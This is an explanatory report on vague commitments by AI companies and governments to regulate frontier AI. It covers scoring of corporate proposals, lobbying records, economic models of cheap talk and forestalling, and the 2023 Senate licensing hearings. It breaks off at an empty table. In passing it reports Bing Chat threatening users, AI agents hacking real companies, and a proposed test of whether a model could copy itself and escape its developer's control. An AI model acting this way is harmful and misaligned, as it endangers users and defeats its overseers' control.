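# Vague commitments to be regulated and their effect on frontier AI policy

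## What a vague commitment to be regulated is

A vague commitment to be regulated is a public statement by an AI company that it welcomes regulation, or by a government that it intends to regulate, without saying what the rules would contain. Such statements have been a regular part of AI policy since 2023, when Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI all asked American lawmakers to oversee the technology, as Bloomberg's *Big Tech Companies Want AI Regulation* (2023) reported. Some people see these statements as an opening for legislators, while others see them as public relations. A narrower question is whether it helps to ask for the missing details before drafters settle the text.

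A recent example comes from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, who published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) on September 9, 2026. The essay's first listed aim includes this sentence: "We want to work with Congress on mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation." "Mandatory" rules out a purely voluntary scheme, and "capability-based" suggests that duties would depend on what a model can do. But a member of Congress drafting a bill from this sentence would not know which companies to cover, what to require of them, how capable a model must be before the duties start, who would inspect, what the penalty would be, or when any of it would begin. The member also would not know whether OpenAI backed any federal bill then in circulation. Lehane mentioned "several serious frontier safety proposals" in Congress but named none, although the text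 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of the most advanced AI, is dated seven weeks before his essay.

### The six details

In this report, a statement in favour of regulation counts as a vague endorsement if it leaves out most of six details: whom the rule covers, what they must do, above what threshold, who checks, what follows a breach, and by what date. Leaving out any one of these can make the others ineffective. For example, a strict duty binds nobody if the threshold is above every existing model, and an audit without consequences is little more than a publication requirement.

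By contrast, Anthropic (2026) proposed a specific incident-reporting rule in its Advanced AI Framework in June. Developers would have to report "critical safety incidents", such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), to a government agency within 15 days of discovering them. The rule would apply to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In the table, a detail scores one point if a drafter could copy it into a bill, half a point if it gives the idea but not a usable rule, and nothing if it is missing.

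| Detail | OpenAI's sentence, from Lehane | Anthropic's incident-reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Missing (0) | AI developers above a stated size (1) |
| What they must do | "Safety regulation", no duty (0) | Report four defined kinds of incident (1) |
| Above what threshold | Capability, but no level (½) | 10²⁵ FLOP, plus the revenue or spending test (1) |
| Who checks | Missing (0) | An "Agency", not named (½) |
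| What follows a breach | Missing (0) | Civil penalties that rise with revenue and repetition, no amounts (½) |
| By what date | Missing (0) | 15 days from discovery (1) |
| Total out of 6 | ½ | 5 |

The scores are coarse, and another reader might change either by about half a point, but that would not close the gap between them. Both statements concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define them by computing power, revenue or both.

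The rest of Lehane's essay is more specific. It limits the proposed duties to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", lists testing, independent assessment and incident reporting among them, and refers readers to a longer blueprint that OpenAI had published on June 2. Khan (2026) reviewed that blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan found no threshold for what counts as frontier and no definition of "severe risk", although the provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all rely on that term. The blueprint would require developers to submit models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests them. However, the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. How much the rule would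 constrain developers therefore depends on how many staff the centre has, which the blueprint leaves to Congress.

Precision is a limited measure of a commitment, because a company can fill in all six details and still offer only what it already does. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objected that a large laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, so such a law would cost it little and burden smaller firms more. Lehane's wish to exempt startups weakens the objection about smaller firms, but not the one about large laboratories.

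Sometimes a company has good reason to leave a detail open. Khan argued that legislators who merely ratify companies' proposals are not setting society's course democratically. Anthropic listed several ways an agency might block dangerous models but did not choose among them, saying the problem was difficult. A company that leaves the penalty to Congress may be evasive or properly modest. The wording alone will not settle which, and the company's behavior once a bill contains a penalty is better evidence.

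### Promises to accept a law, to behave without one, and to pass one

When a company says it will accept a law, it is making a promise about its political conduct, which can be tested against what it does about actual bills. Lehane wrote that OpenAI expects to "support legislation that materially raises the safety bar". The same essay is specific about state law and endorses four California bills by number, including SB 813 on independent assessment organisations and AB 1405 on AI auditors. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement could influence whether the governor signed them but not their text.

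A call for a federal law can also be a call for preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. According to Brooks Pierce's *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a House discussion draft of June 2026 would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not state laws on their use. President Trump has urged Congress to supersede state AI rules. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported Anthropic's response that Congress should not do so without a "rigorous" federal law to replace them. Two companies can therefore both "support federal regulation" but disagree about whether state laws should apply until the federal rules work. Khan saw the same danger in OpenAI's blueprint, which sets out preemption in far more detail than the testing methods meant to replace state law.

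A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, to a government or to everyone, to behave in a certain way without a law requiring it. Breaking the promise carries no legal penalty of its own. Lehane also makes one in his essay, writing that OpenAI "will slow or stop" developing or deploying systems it cannot safeguard if going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. Companies usually put such promises in a safety framework, a published document that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as its "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks", went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Revising a framework does not break it, and a revision may well be an improvement, but the company that made the promise also controls the text. Voluntary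 commitments can also make laws less likely, if legislators conclude that the problem is already being handled. Lehane wrote that industry standards would "complement—not replace" mandatory ones.

Governments can promise to pass a law, but the people who make that promise often do not control the votes. Much of what politicians say is not a promise at all, so they have not broken their word if no law follows. On September 15, 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune told reporters that Congress could "put guardrails around those types of more consequential threats" without harming American competitiveness, according to *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). Thune gave none of the six details, and he claimed only that Congress could act, not that it would. Two weeks later, with AI executives at the White House, House Speaker Mike Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation,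 according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

### How a position reaches lawmakers, and what the record keeps

Judging a company's promise to accept a law requires knowing what the company told lawmakers. The channels companies use to communicate with lawmakers leave quite different records.

Testimony at a hearing is public, and legislators can follow up on the spot, but it doesn't show what the company is asking for elsewhere. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned Congress about the dangers of AI. A week later he told reporters in London that OpenAI would "cease operating" in the European Union if it could not comply with the rules there, a remark he clarified the next day. Bloomberg also saw signs of quieter lobbying in Brussels: position papers, closed-door meetings, and draft amendments in which IBM sought to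 exclude general-purpose AI from the EU's law and Microsoft sought to pass the regulatory checks to its customers.

After a hearing, American legislators can send witnesses written questions, and committees commonly publish the answers. This is probably the best way to get the six details, because legislators can ask about a specific threshold or penalty, and readers of the published answers can see when a witness hasn't answered. The answers tend to arrive weeks later, though, after attention has moved on. Responses to government consultations are longer and better argued. But the government chooses the questions, and a company's response gives its opening position, which may be some way from what it would accept.

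The most direct record is a registered position, which is a stance on a named bill, such as "support if amended" or "oppose", that an organisation files with a legislature. Montana, Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin all require lobbyists to disclose which side they are on, according to a chart in Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026), and a bill before the New York legislature would add a similar duty there. Colorado's system is unusually detailed. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Legislative Positions* rules, lobbyists must report every change of position with its dates, up to five a month for each client, so a researcher can see whether a company dropped its opposition before or after an amendment. *CHORUS*, a dataset built from such records, contains more than 13 million positions from 17 state legislatures over 25 years. The entries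 still omit a lot, including which amendment "amending" refers to and whether a company that files "support" spends anything on getting the bill passed.

The U.S. federal record is much weaker on this point. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), organisations that lobby must file quarterly reports listing their spending, the issues and bill numbers they lobbied on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the lobbyists involved. They need not disclose which side they took. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in spending, four lobbyists, and contacts with both chambers, the White House and two departments. Its longest description of the issues is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright", and it lists no bills. The guidance requires a bill number whenever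 lobbying concerns a bill, but an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI's lobbyists discussed no particular bill in those three months or the entry is incomplete.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, show how much work it takes to determine where interest groups stand on bills. They used a language model to read federal lobbying reports from 2009 to 2022 and classify each group's stance on each bill. Where the reports said too little, they predicted the stance from networks of lobbyists, bills and legislators. About 70% of the 279,104 positions in their dataset came from the network method. That method was right about 79% of the time in testing and did worst at identifying opposition, the stance one would most want to detect in a company that says it welcomes regulation.

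Two further gaps affect AI companies in particular. A person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time they spend working for that client. A chief executive who flies in to meet senators will usually fall below that threshold, so the company must report the cost of the trip but need not name the executive. Trade associations file under their own names, and a member that only pays dues and attends general meetings does not count as an active participant in their lobbying. A company can therefore praise regulation in public while its association lobbies against the bill. Private meetings leave the smallest record. Unless someone leaks the details, a disclosure form shows at most which chamber or agency was contacted.

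### What would show that asking made a difference

When legislators press a company for details and a detailed law follows, their questions may have played no part. Events in September 2026 show how hard it is to separate the causes. On September 3, the state legislators behind three frontier AI laws called recent cases of AI agents hacking real companies a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Six days later, Lehane announced support for the four California bills, some of which OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse, and attributed the change to a jump in AI capabilities. If someone had pressed OpenAI for specifics in August, that pressure could have been mistaken for the cause.

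Party politics can keep even a detailed proposal from becoming law, whoever makes it. Anthropic's June framework was far more precise than most corporate proposals, and on November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published another letter setting out five areas of regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside the company. A September Associated Press story, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence" in Washington.

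Rival lobbying also makes a company's influence hard to judge. Kim and colleagues found a strong correlation between the positions groups take and how far bills progress, but groups may save their support for bills that already look likely to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that the most burdensome state bills had failed while more moderate ones became law. A company that gives precise support only to moderate bills will therefore look influential even if its support had no effect.

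An experiment would settle whether asking for details early makes a difference. Researchers would put the six questions to a random half of a group of companies with equally vague endorsements, before any draft exists, and compare the rules that result. Nobody can do that with national legislation, because one law covers all the companies. The nearest substitute is to compare two cases with similar companies, politics and recent incidents, where someone asked for details early in only one. If the rules were just as specific in the case where nobody asked, and companies kept them just as well, that would count heavily against the value of asking.

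In a single case, a question to a company probably shaped a bill if a threshold or penalty was absent from the draft before the question, appeared in the company's answer, and was then added to the bill. The answer can also weaken the bill if legislators treat the company's first number as a ceiling and write a weaker rule than they would have written unprompted. Later, a company might hold back from opposing a bill because legislators could quote its own answer. That effect is hard to observe, but the order of events is fairly easy to check because drafts, written answers and registered positions usually carry dates.

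## Why an endorsement without details could change a law

Dated drafts and letters can show that a company's answer came before a clause in a bill, but they don't explain why a statement with almost no content would influence a law. Economists have several explanations, many of them worked out for polluting industries, which lead to different advice about asking for details. A vague endorsement might be empty talk that legislators should mostly ignore. It might reassure people who would otherwise have campaigned for a law. A company might use it to steer a law that it expects to pass anyway. Or the company might be vague because it doesn't yet know what the right rule is.

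### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a message that takes no effort or money to send and does not bind the sender. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the listener can still learn something from such a message when the sender has a stake in the outcome, but the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

Suppose the best strictness for an AI safety rule, x, lies between 0 (no rule) and 1 (the strictest rule anyone would consider), and every value is equally likely. Only the company knows x, because only the company has tested its models thoroughly. The legislator wants a rule of strictness x, while the company wants x − b, where b is its bias towards a laxer rule. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual rule and the rule it wants.

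Suppose b is 0.1. If the legislator believed whatever number the company gave, a company that knew x was 0.8 would report 0.7 and get the policy it wanted. A legislator who expects this adds 0.1 to every report. The company then reports 0.6, the legislator adds 0.2, and soon the legislator can learn nothing about x from the reported number.

A cruder report can survive. Let the company say only "light" or "strict", with the dividing line at t. A legislator who hears "light" knows that x is between 0 and t and does best to choose the midpoint, t/2. After "strict", the best choice is (1 + t)/2. The company will report honestly only if, when x is exactly t, it doesn't care which of the two rules it gets. Its preferred rule, t − b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

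t − b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ + 2b.

With b = 0.1, the line is at 0.7 and the two rules are 0.35 and 0.85. If x is 0.8, the company would like a rule of 0.7, but it can only get 0.35 or 0.85. Since 0.85 is closer to 0.7, it truthfully says "strict".

Dean (2017) derives the general pattern in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. Each range of values must be 4b shorter than the one below it, which limits how many ranges fit between 0 and 1. The table shows the most a company can convey at three levels of bias.

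| Company's bias, b | Messages the legislator can believe | Dividing lines | Resulting rules | Legislator's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 | 0.27, 0.70, 0.93 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.35, 0.85 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | None | None | 0.50 whatever the company says | 0.083 |

These are best cases because, as Dean notes, there is always another outcome in which the legislator ignores the company and the company, knowing this, says whatever it likes. But if the two communicate, both gain. At b = 0.1 the company's average loss falls from 0.093 to 0.041, so even a biased company has reason to want legislators to believe it. The message "light" covers 70% of the possibilities and "strict" only 30%, so a legislator learns more from a company that asks for a strict rule than from one that says a light rule is enough.

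Detail alone gives a legislator no reason to trust a statement more. In this game, a company that reports "0.62" is no more believable than one that says "light", because a company loses nothing by sending either message. Naming a threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes no more effort than writing "capability-based". A detailed statement becomes more credible only if the company would lose something by contradicting it later.

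*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) added a penalty for lying to Sobel and Crawford's model. The sender wants to look as good as possible, but the penalty grows with the size of the lie. When the penalty is tiny, almost everyone makes the most flattering claim available, so listeners learn almost nothing from it. As the penalty becomes more severe, senders still exaggerate, but listeners can discount the exaggeration and recover more of the truth.

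Kartik also let senders make vague claims, such as that the truth lies between 0.1 and 0.3. In the equilibria Kartik constructed, the listener treats such a claim as if the sender had named the least flattering value in the range, because a sender with something better to report could have said so just as easily. By the same reasoning, if a company wants to appear willing to accept tough rules, legislators should read its support for "mandatory safety regulation" as support for the weakest rule those words could describe. This reading is fair only if the company knows its own position and could state it as easily as the vague version, so it would be unfair to a company whose managers still disagree about audits.

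If cheap talk is the right explanation, the value of asking for details depends on where the company gives its answer. A threshold that a chief executive mentions over lunch commits the company to no more than the original endorsement did. A written answer that a committee publishes, or a letter to a legislature about a named bill, is harder to disown.

In another of Dean's examples, a bare "yes" can be enough to make cooperation possible. A hunt succeeds only if every villager joins, and each villager privately knows how burdensome hunting would be. If they can't talk, nobody hunts. But if each first announces yes or no, the villagers for whom the hunt is worthwhile have no reason to lie, and the hunt goes ahead when everyone says yes. AI companies might be in a similar position if each would accept mandatory testing provided its rivals had to accept it too. Legislators would then learn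 from a round of endorsements without details that a law is feasible. The comparison fails, however, if a company gains by continuing at full speed while its rivals slow down. In that case every company says yes, including those that plan to fight the bill.

### Forestalling a law

Legislators rarely act on safety without outside pressure, and the people who supply it have to decide whether a campaign is worth the trouble. Forestalling a law means avoiding it by acting, or promising to act, voluntarily first. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this for pollution. Companies choose how much to clean up voluntarily, and the public sees this and decides whether organising is worth the effort. If the public organises, both sides lobby and the government sets a mandatory standard. Companies can prevent a campaign by cleaning up just enough to make it not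 worthwhile.

Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public, and a successful campaign for it would cost 6. The public would gain 4 by campaigning, so it campaigns. Now suppose the companies promise voluntary measures that the public believes are worth 5. A law would add only another 5, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the public does not campaign. Any promise that the public believed was worth more than 4 would have the same effect. If the companies deliver the full 5, everyone is better off, because the public has 5 instead of 4 and nobody has spent anything on lobbying. If the measures turn out to be worth only 2, the public ends up with 2 less than if it had campaigned.

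Forestalling works only when campaigning is neither too hard nor too easy. If the campaign cost 11, nobody would campaign and the companies wouldn't have to promise anything. If it cost 1, perhaps because an accident had already angered voters, the promise would have to be worth more than 9, and the companies might as well accept the law. Maxwell and colleagues found the same pattern in their full model. They also found that, under certain conditions on how the two sides' lobbying interacts, the public gains whenever companies forestall a law.

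That reassuring result depends on an assumption that rarely holds for AI. In the 1998 working-paper version, Maxwell and colleagues assumed that voluntary action is binding, for instance because a company has built the cleaner process into its factory. By contrast, a company can quickly revise a safety framework. In the example above, the public loses only when the promise delivers less than 4, which the assumption rules out.

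In *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, Glachant studied unenforceable promises made by polluters under the threat of a legal quota. He found that such promises can still do better than legislation when lobbying of Congress is very effective and neither the company nor the regulator heavily discounts the future. Lobbying matters because it would have weakened the law anyway. Patience matters because a patient company has more reason to keep its word if breaking it would revive the threat of a law. An AI company that thinks the next two years will decide who leads the industry is not patient in this sense, so Glachant's result is less reassuring here than it looks.

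The evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation is fairly good. Maxwell and colleagues studied seventeen toxic chemicals whose releases in the United States fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, even though the chemicals were unregulated. States with more conservation-group members per head had lower releases, even after the study corrected for the possibility that pollution leads people to join such groups. The federal government had also begun requiring companies to publish their releases in 1987, so embarrassment may explain some of the decline. The data also don't show that the companies' response kept a law from passing.

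Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested that missing step with experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. The researchers told participants about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how much government regulation they wanted. Relatively modest programmes reduced support for stringent rules in all three groups, even though activists and officials follow policy more closely than most voters. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. An industry-wide pledge from AI companies might therefore reduce the demand for a law by more than the same promises made one at a time.

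These experiments deserve more weight than the pollution data on this point, because the researchers controlled what people heard. But what people want in an experiment may not predict how a legislature votes. According to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a later paper on the same question, scholars had generally not asked whether companies' voluntary action changes what voters want, and Malhotra and colleagues' study of six environmental issues was a notable exception. The programmes were also actions by companies, rather than statements that the government should regulate them.

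A plain endorsement of regulation could have the opposite effect. It contains no voluntary measures, so it doesn't reduce what a law would add. It may also suggest that the industry won't fight, so campaigners expect a campaign to cost less. In the example, if the expected cost falls from 6 to 3, a promise worth 5 no longer stops the public from campaigning. But campaigners may also hear "we support mandatory rules", conclude that a law is coming anyway, and leave the work to others.

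On the forestalling account, early questions should help a good deal, because they let people find out whether a promise is worth 5 or 2 while they can still campaign. Timing also matters because voluntary action can slow the government down. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models activists, companies and a regulator, and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Questions could backfire, though, if a company answers with a precise and honest promise worth 4.1, which is enough to end the campaign but leaves the public barely better off than the law would have. Other industries offer some data on whether companies keep precise promises better than vague ones.

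### Supporting a law for strategic reasons

A company may support a law that it would rather not have. Suppose a weak federal law would cost it 2 and strict state laws would cost it 5. The weak law passes if the company backs it. If the company fights it, there is a probability q that no law passes, and otherwise the strict laws follow, so fighting costs 5 × (1 − q) on average. Fighting is cheaper if q is above 60%. Once q falls below that, the company announces that it welcomes federal regulation, because it now thinks strict state laws are more likely, even though its opinion of regulation hasn't changed.

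OpenAI endorsed four California bills after the legislature had passed them, which fits this account. The endorsement also fits OpenAI's stated reason, a jump in AI capabilities, and is not enough on its own to tell which explanation is right. A company's support is better evidence of its real preferences if it comes while the bill could still easily fail.

Once a company expects a law, it can try to shape the terms. For example, a manufacturer might back a mandatory climate law but ask for credit for emissions cuts it has already made. It may be sincere about both. But the credit would make the law less expensive for the manufacturer, and if it said only that it supports mandatory climate rules, it would leave out the credit, which matters most to its competitors.

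Some companies may even prefer a law to no law because it hurts their rivals more. Innes and Sam (2008) listed the hope of prompting tighter standards that raise rivals' costs as one possible motive for voluntary pollution cuts. A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a safety audit costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $10 billion and 40% at one with $50 million.

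This motive is plausible for AI because the industry already favours large companies. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly because training is very expensive and serving each extra customer is cheap. They named "strategic lobbying" as one way leading companies might keep new ones out. They also argued that these companies may need regulation like that of public utilities, including safety standards. A rule that suits the largest developers can therefore still be a good rule, and their request for it is only weak evidence either way.

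The size threshold best tests this explanation. A company that wants to burden smaller rivals needs a rule that covers them. If it supports exempting smaller companies, as Anthropic did in its incident-reporting proposal, most of the advantage disappears. Some remains, because a company just above the threshold pays the same fixed costs as one twenty times its size. Legislators who ask early about coverage and thresholds can therefore learn how much a company might gain over smaller rivals, which they can't learn from a general statement of support.

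A company asked for details may not give them, however, because it has little reason to describe an acceptable law while it thinks one is unlikely. When a law becomes likely, the company will supply plenty of detail without being asked, and the detail will favour the company. If strategic support is the main explanation for vague endorsements, asking therefore adds little. It may even do harm if busy drafters copy the answer into the bill because nobody else has sent them usable text.

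### When detail comes too early

A company may also leave out details because it doesn't know what the law should say. Researchers learn new things about AI every month, but legislatures take years to amend a statute, so a mistake can stay in the law after researchers have learned better. For example, a law might set a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, which can be a poor guide to the danger the model poses. If the legislature chooses the wrong number, the law may burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Companies will also have hired staff and designed products around the number, and some will defend it.

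Vague wording can also hold a coalition together. In a committee of nine, for example, three members might want licences, three might want outside audits and three might want only published safety reports. All nine can still vote to work on "mandatory safety rules". If someone insists on specifics at the first meeting, no option has more than three votes and the effort may end there. After months of hearings, some members will have changed their minds, and the others will have put in enough work to want a result.

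The argument is stronger when combined with Kartik's. An answer is credible because contradicting it later would hurt the company, and this is true even if the company has good reasons to change its mind. Suppose a developer tells Congress in March that models below a certain size are safe, then finds in June that they aren't. It must either correct itself in public and look evasive, or defend a number it no longer believes. Legislators who demand early commitments may therefore get answers that are more honest but worse informed.

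Some policymakers and researchers take a related view of AI law as a whole, that strong measures should wait for better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes and criticises the article by Bommasani and colleagues.

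Casper and colleagues replied by distinguishing substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation limits how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents or document their security. Casper and colleagues conceded that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argued that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the evidence that everyone says is missing. A registration threshold set too low makes some companies fill in forms unnecessarily, but without registration the government may not know which models exist.

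Waiting also leaves companies in control of the evidence. Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant sometimes threatened users after its launch in February 2023. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. They added that calls for more evidence can be as vague as calls for regulation. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks. Casper and colleagues described the milestones as "extremely easy to agree with" but too imprecise for anyone to know when they had been met.

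Their historical argument is weaker. They compared today's demands for evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and the wording is closely similar. But in both cases the danger turned out to be real, and a fair test would also count cases where waiting for evidence kept a legislature from passing a bad law. They also considered process rules a light burden, partly because the major developers had already promised to do much of what the rules would require. That is less reassuring for a mid-sized company that has promised nothing and would have to pay for an independent assessment.

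Distinguishing process from substance is still the best answer to the worry about early detail, because it separates the details that depend on science from those that don't. Nobody can yet say with confidence how capable a model must be before its release becomes unacceptable, but a company can say today whether it would accept an outside inspector, whether fines should follow a missed report, and how many days it needs to file one. Legislators can also ask for a capability threshold without writing it into the statute, by letting an agency set it and requiring a review every year. This keeps most of the benefit of asking and avoids much of the risk of a lasting mistake. The coalition problem remains, since disagreements about inspectors and fines can divide a committee as easily as disagreements about thresholds.

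A company that is sincerely uncertain about the technology should therefore be vague about the level of danger that triggers a duty, but specific about who checks compliance and the penalties for a breach. Lehane's sentence for OpenAI was vague about all three. Anthropic's incident-reporting rule did nearly the opposite of what sincere uncertainty would predict, since it was exact about the threshold but less specific about the agency and the penalties. Deference to Congress could explain why those parts were less specific, but uncertainty about the technology could not.

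## The 2023 calls for AI licensing in the US Congress

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to consider government licences for the most powerful AI models. A licence is stricter than most safety rules because a company must wait for an agency's permission before it acts. Senator Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he couldn't recall large companies coming to senators to "plead with us to regulate them". Senators pressed for details the same morning, sent written questions afterwards, and published a licensing plan less than four months later, but Congress did not pass a licensing law.

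### What Altman asked for

In his opening statement, Altman said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing for models above "a threshold of capabilities" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, transcript, 2024). He did not say who would grant the licences or what a company would have to do to get one.

Altman soon gave more detail when the senators questioned him. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a regulator's licence. Altman agreed that AI needed a similar agency with the power to revoke licences. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three reforms and told one of them, "please don't just use concepts." Altman proposed an agency to license any work above a certain scale of capabilities, tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by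 independent experts. His example of a test was whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's control.

Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, pointed out that any law would have to define what it covered. Altman said the easiest way to draw the line would be by the amount of computing power used in training, but he would prefer a list of dangerous capabilities. When Ossoff asked which ones, Altman offered to send a considered answer later. Pressed to try anyway, he named manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create novel biological agents. He did not say how much computing power or what test score should bring a model under the law.

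Altman also limited the proposal in two ways. He told Peter Welch of Vermont that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that startups and open-source developers needed room to work, which makes it less likely that he wanted licences mainly to burden smaller rivals. He told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that existing models did not need a licensing agency, and that he wanted one for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The licence he described would not have applied to anything OpenAI was selling. The company was not training GPT-5 at the time and had no plans to start within six months.

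### The written questions

Kennedy had asked Altman to send him the details of the tests, and Altman had agreed. Four senators then submitted written questions. Altman replied in *Questions for the Record* (2023) on June 22, five weeks after the hearing.

Kennedy asked for "a specific list of tests that a model has to pass" before release. Altman instead described OpenAI's internal process, in which the company tested new models extensively and a safety board reviewed those likely to be much more capable than their predecessors. The company sometimes set targets, such as refusing "a certain percentage" of outputs in a risk category, but Altman gave no percentages. At other times it judged whether its understanding of the risks had settled enough. Altman answered more fully when Kennedy asked which dangerous capabilities OpenAI tested for, enclosing the GPT-4 System Card, the company's published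 account of that model's risks and testing, with page references. But a legislator can't turn one company's tests of one model into a standard for every company without knowing what counts as a pass.

Durbin asked Altman which "specific guardrails and/or regulations" he supported. Altman replied with the same five paragraphs, word for word, that he had sent Kennedy in reply to a question about the most important factors in AI legislation. In them, he supports registration, disclosure and licensing for future models but leaves open "precisely how to define such models" and how to protect smaller firms. His written answers don't mention a new agency, independent audits or the loss of a licence, all of which he had supported at the hearing.

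| Detail | Altman's opening statement | Altman under questioning | Altman's written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Missing (0) | The leading developers, with more room for small ones (½) | Left open (0) |
| What they must do | Licensing and testing (½) | Get a licence, pass tests, accept audits, but no pass marks (½) | Register, disclose, get a licence, on conditions that "could" apply (½) |
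| Above what threshold | Capability, but no level (½) | Computing power or two named capabilities, but no levels (½) | More capable than models already shown to be safe (½) |
| Who checks | Missing (0) | A new agency and independent experts (1) | Missing (0) |
| What follows a breach | Missing (0) | Loss of the licence (1) | Missing (0) |
| By what date | Missing (0) | Missing (0) | Missing (0) |
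| Total out of 6 | 1 | 3½ | 1 |

Altman's written answers gave less detail than his spoken ones, although one would expect more. They did not withdraw anything he had said aloud, and the committee had both. Ossoff could reject a first spoken answer and ask again, but the published record contains only one round of written questions. The wording of the questions also mattered, because nobody asked Altman in writing how much computing power should trigger a licence, what the fine should be, or when the duty should start.

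### IBM's and Microsoft's proposals

IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, testified beside Altman but proposed regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach IBM called "precision regulation". Companies would have to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system and assess high-risk systems for bias and other effects on the public.

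Montgomery's position on an agency changed during the hearing. When Graham asked whether the country needed one, she said, "I don't think so." Later Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether she could imagine needing a specialised agency, and she said, "Oh, absolutely. Yes." By June 5 she preferred to rely on existing regulators. Montgomery (2023), in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, also asked for federal law to override state laws, opposed letting individuals sue under the new rules, and saw no need for a new liability framework.

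Her written answers were shorter than Altman's and easier to use. They were also convenient for IBM, since she wanted the rules to target the companies whose AI systems interact with individuals and noted that IBM itself had little consumer business.

Microsoft's position was closer to OpenAI's. In May 2023 it published a blueprint, *Governing AI*, that called for licences for highly capable models. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the idea to the same subcommittee on September 12 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2025). "You do need a license from the Government before you go forward," he said of the most advanced models and the riskiest applications, comparing it to a driving licence. He also wanted emergency brakes on AI systems that control infrastructure such as the electricity grid. Under his proposal, other agencies would keep their responsibilities, so the Food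 and Drug Administration would still approve drugs developed with AI.

Smith supported a licence, but he declined when Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, asked him to commit on the spot to raising the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot above 13 and verifying users' ages. Smith said his colleagues didn't want him making news without talking to them first. That was a reasonable answer for an executive, but Hawley was asking for a change to a product already in use, while a licensing law was at best months away.

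### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Hawley and the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, had announced their own plan four days before Smith testified. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), available in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, would require AI companies to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a company would have to run programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and people harmed by an AI system could sue.

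| Detail | IBM | Microsoft | The senators' framework |
|---|---|---|---|
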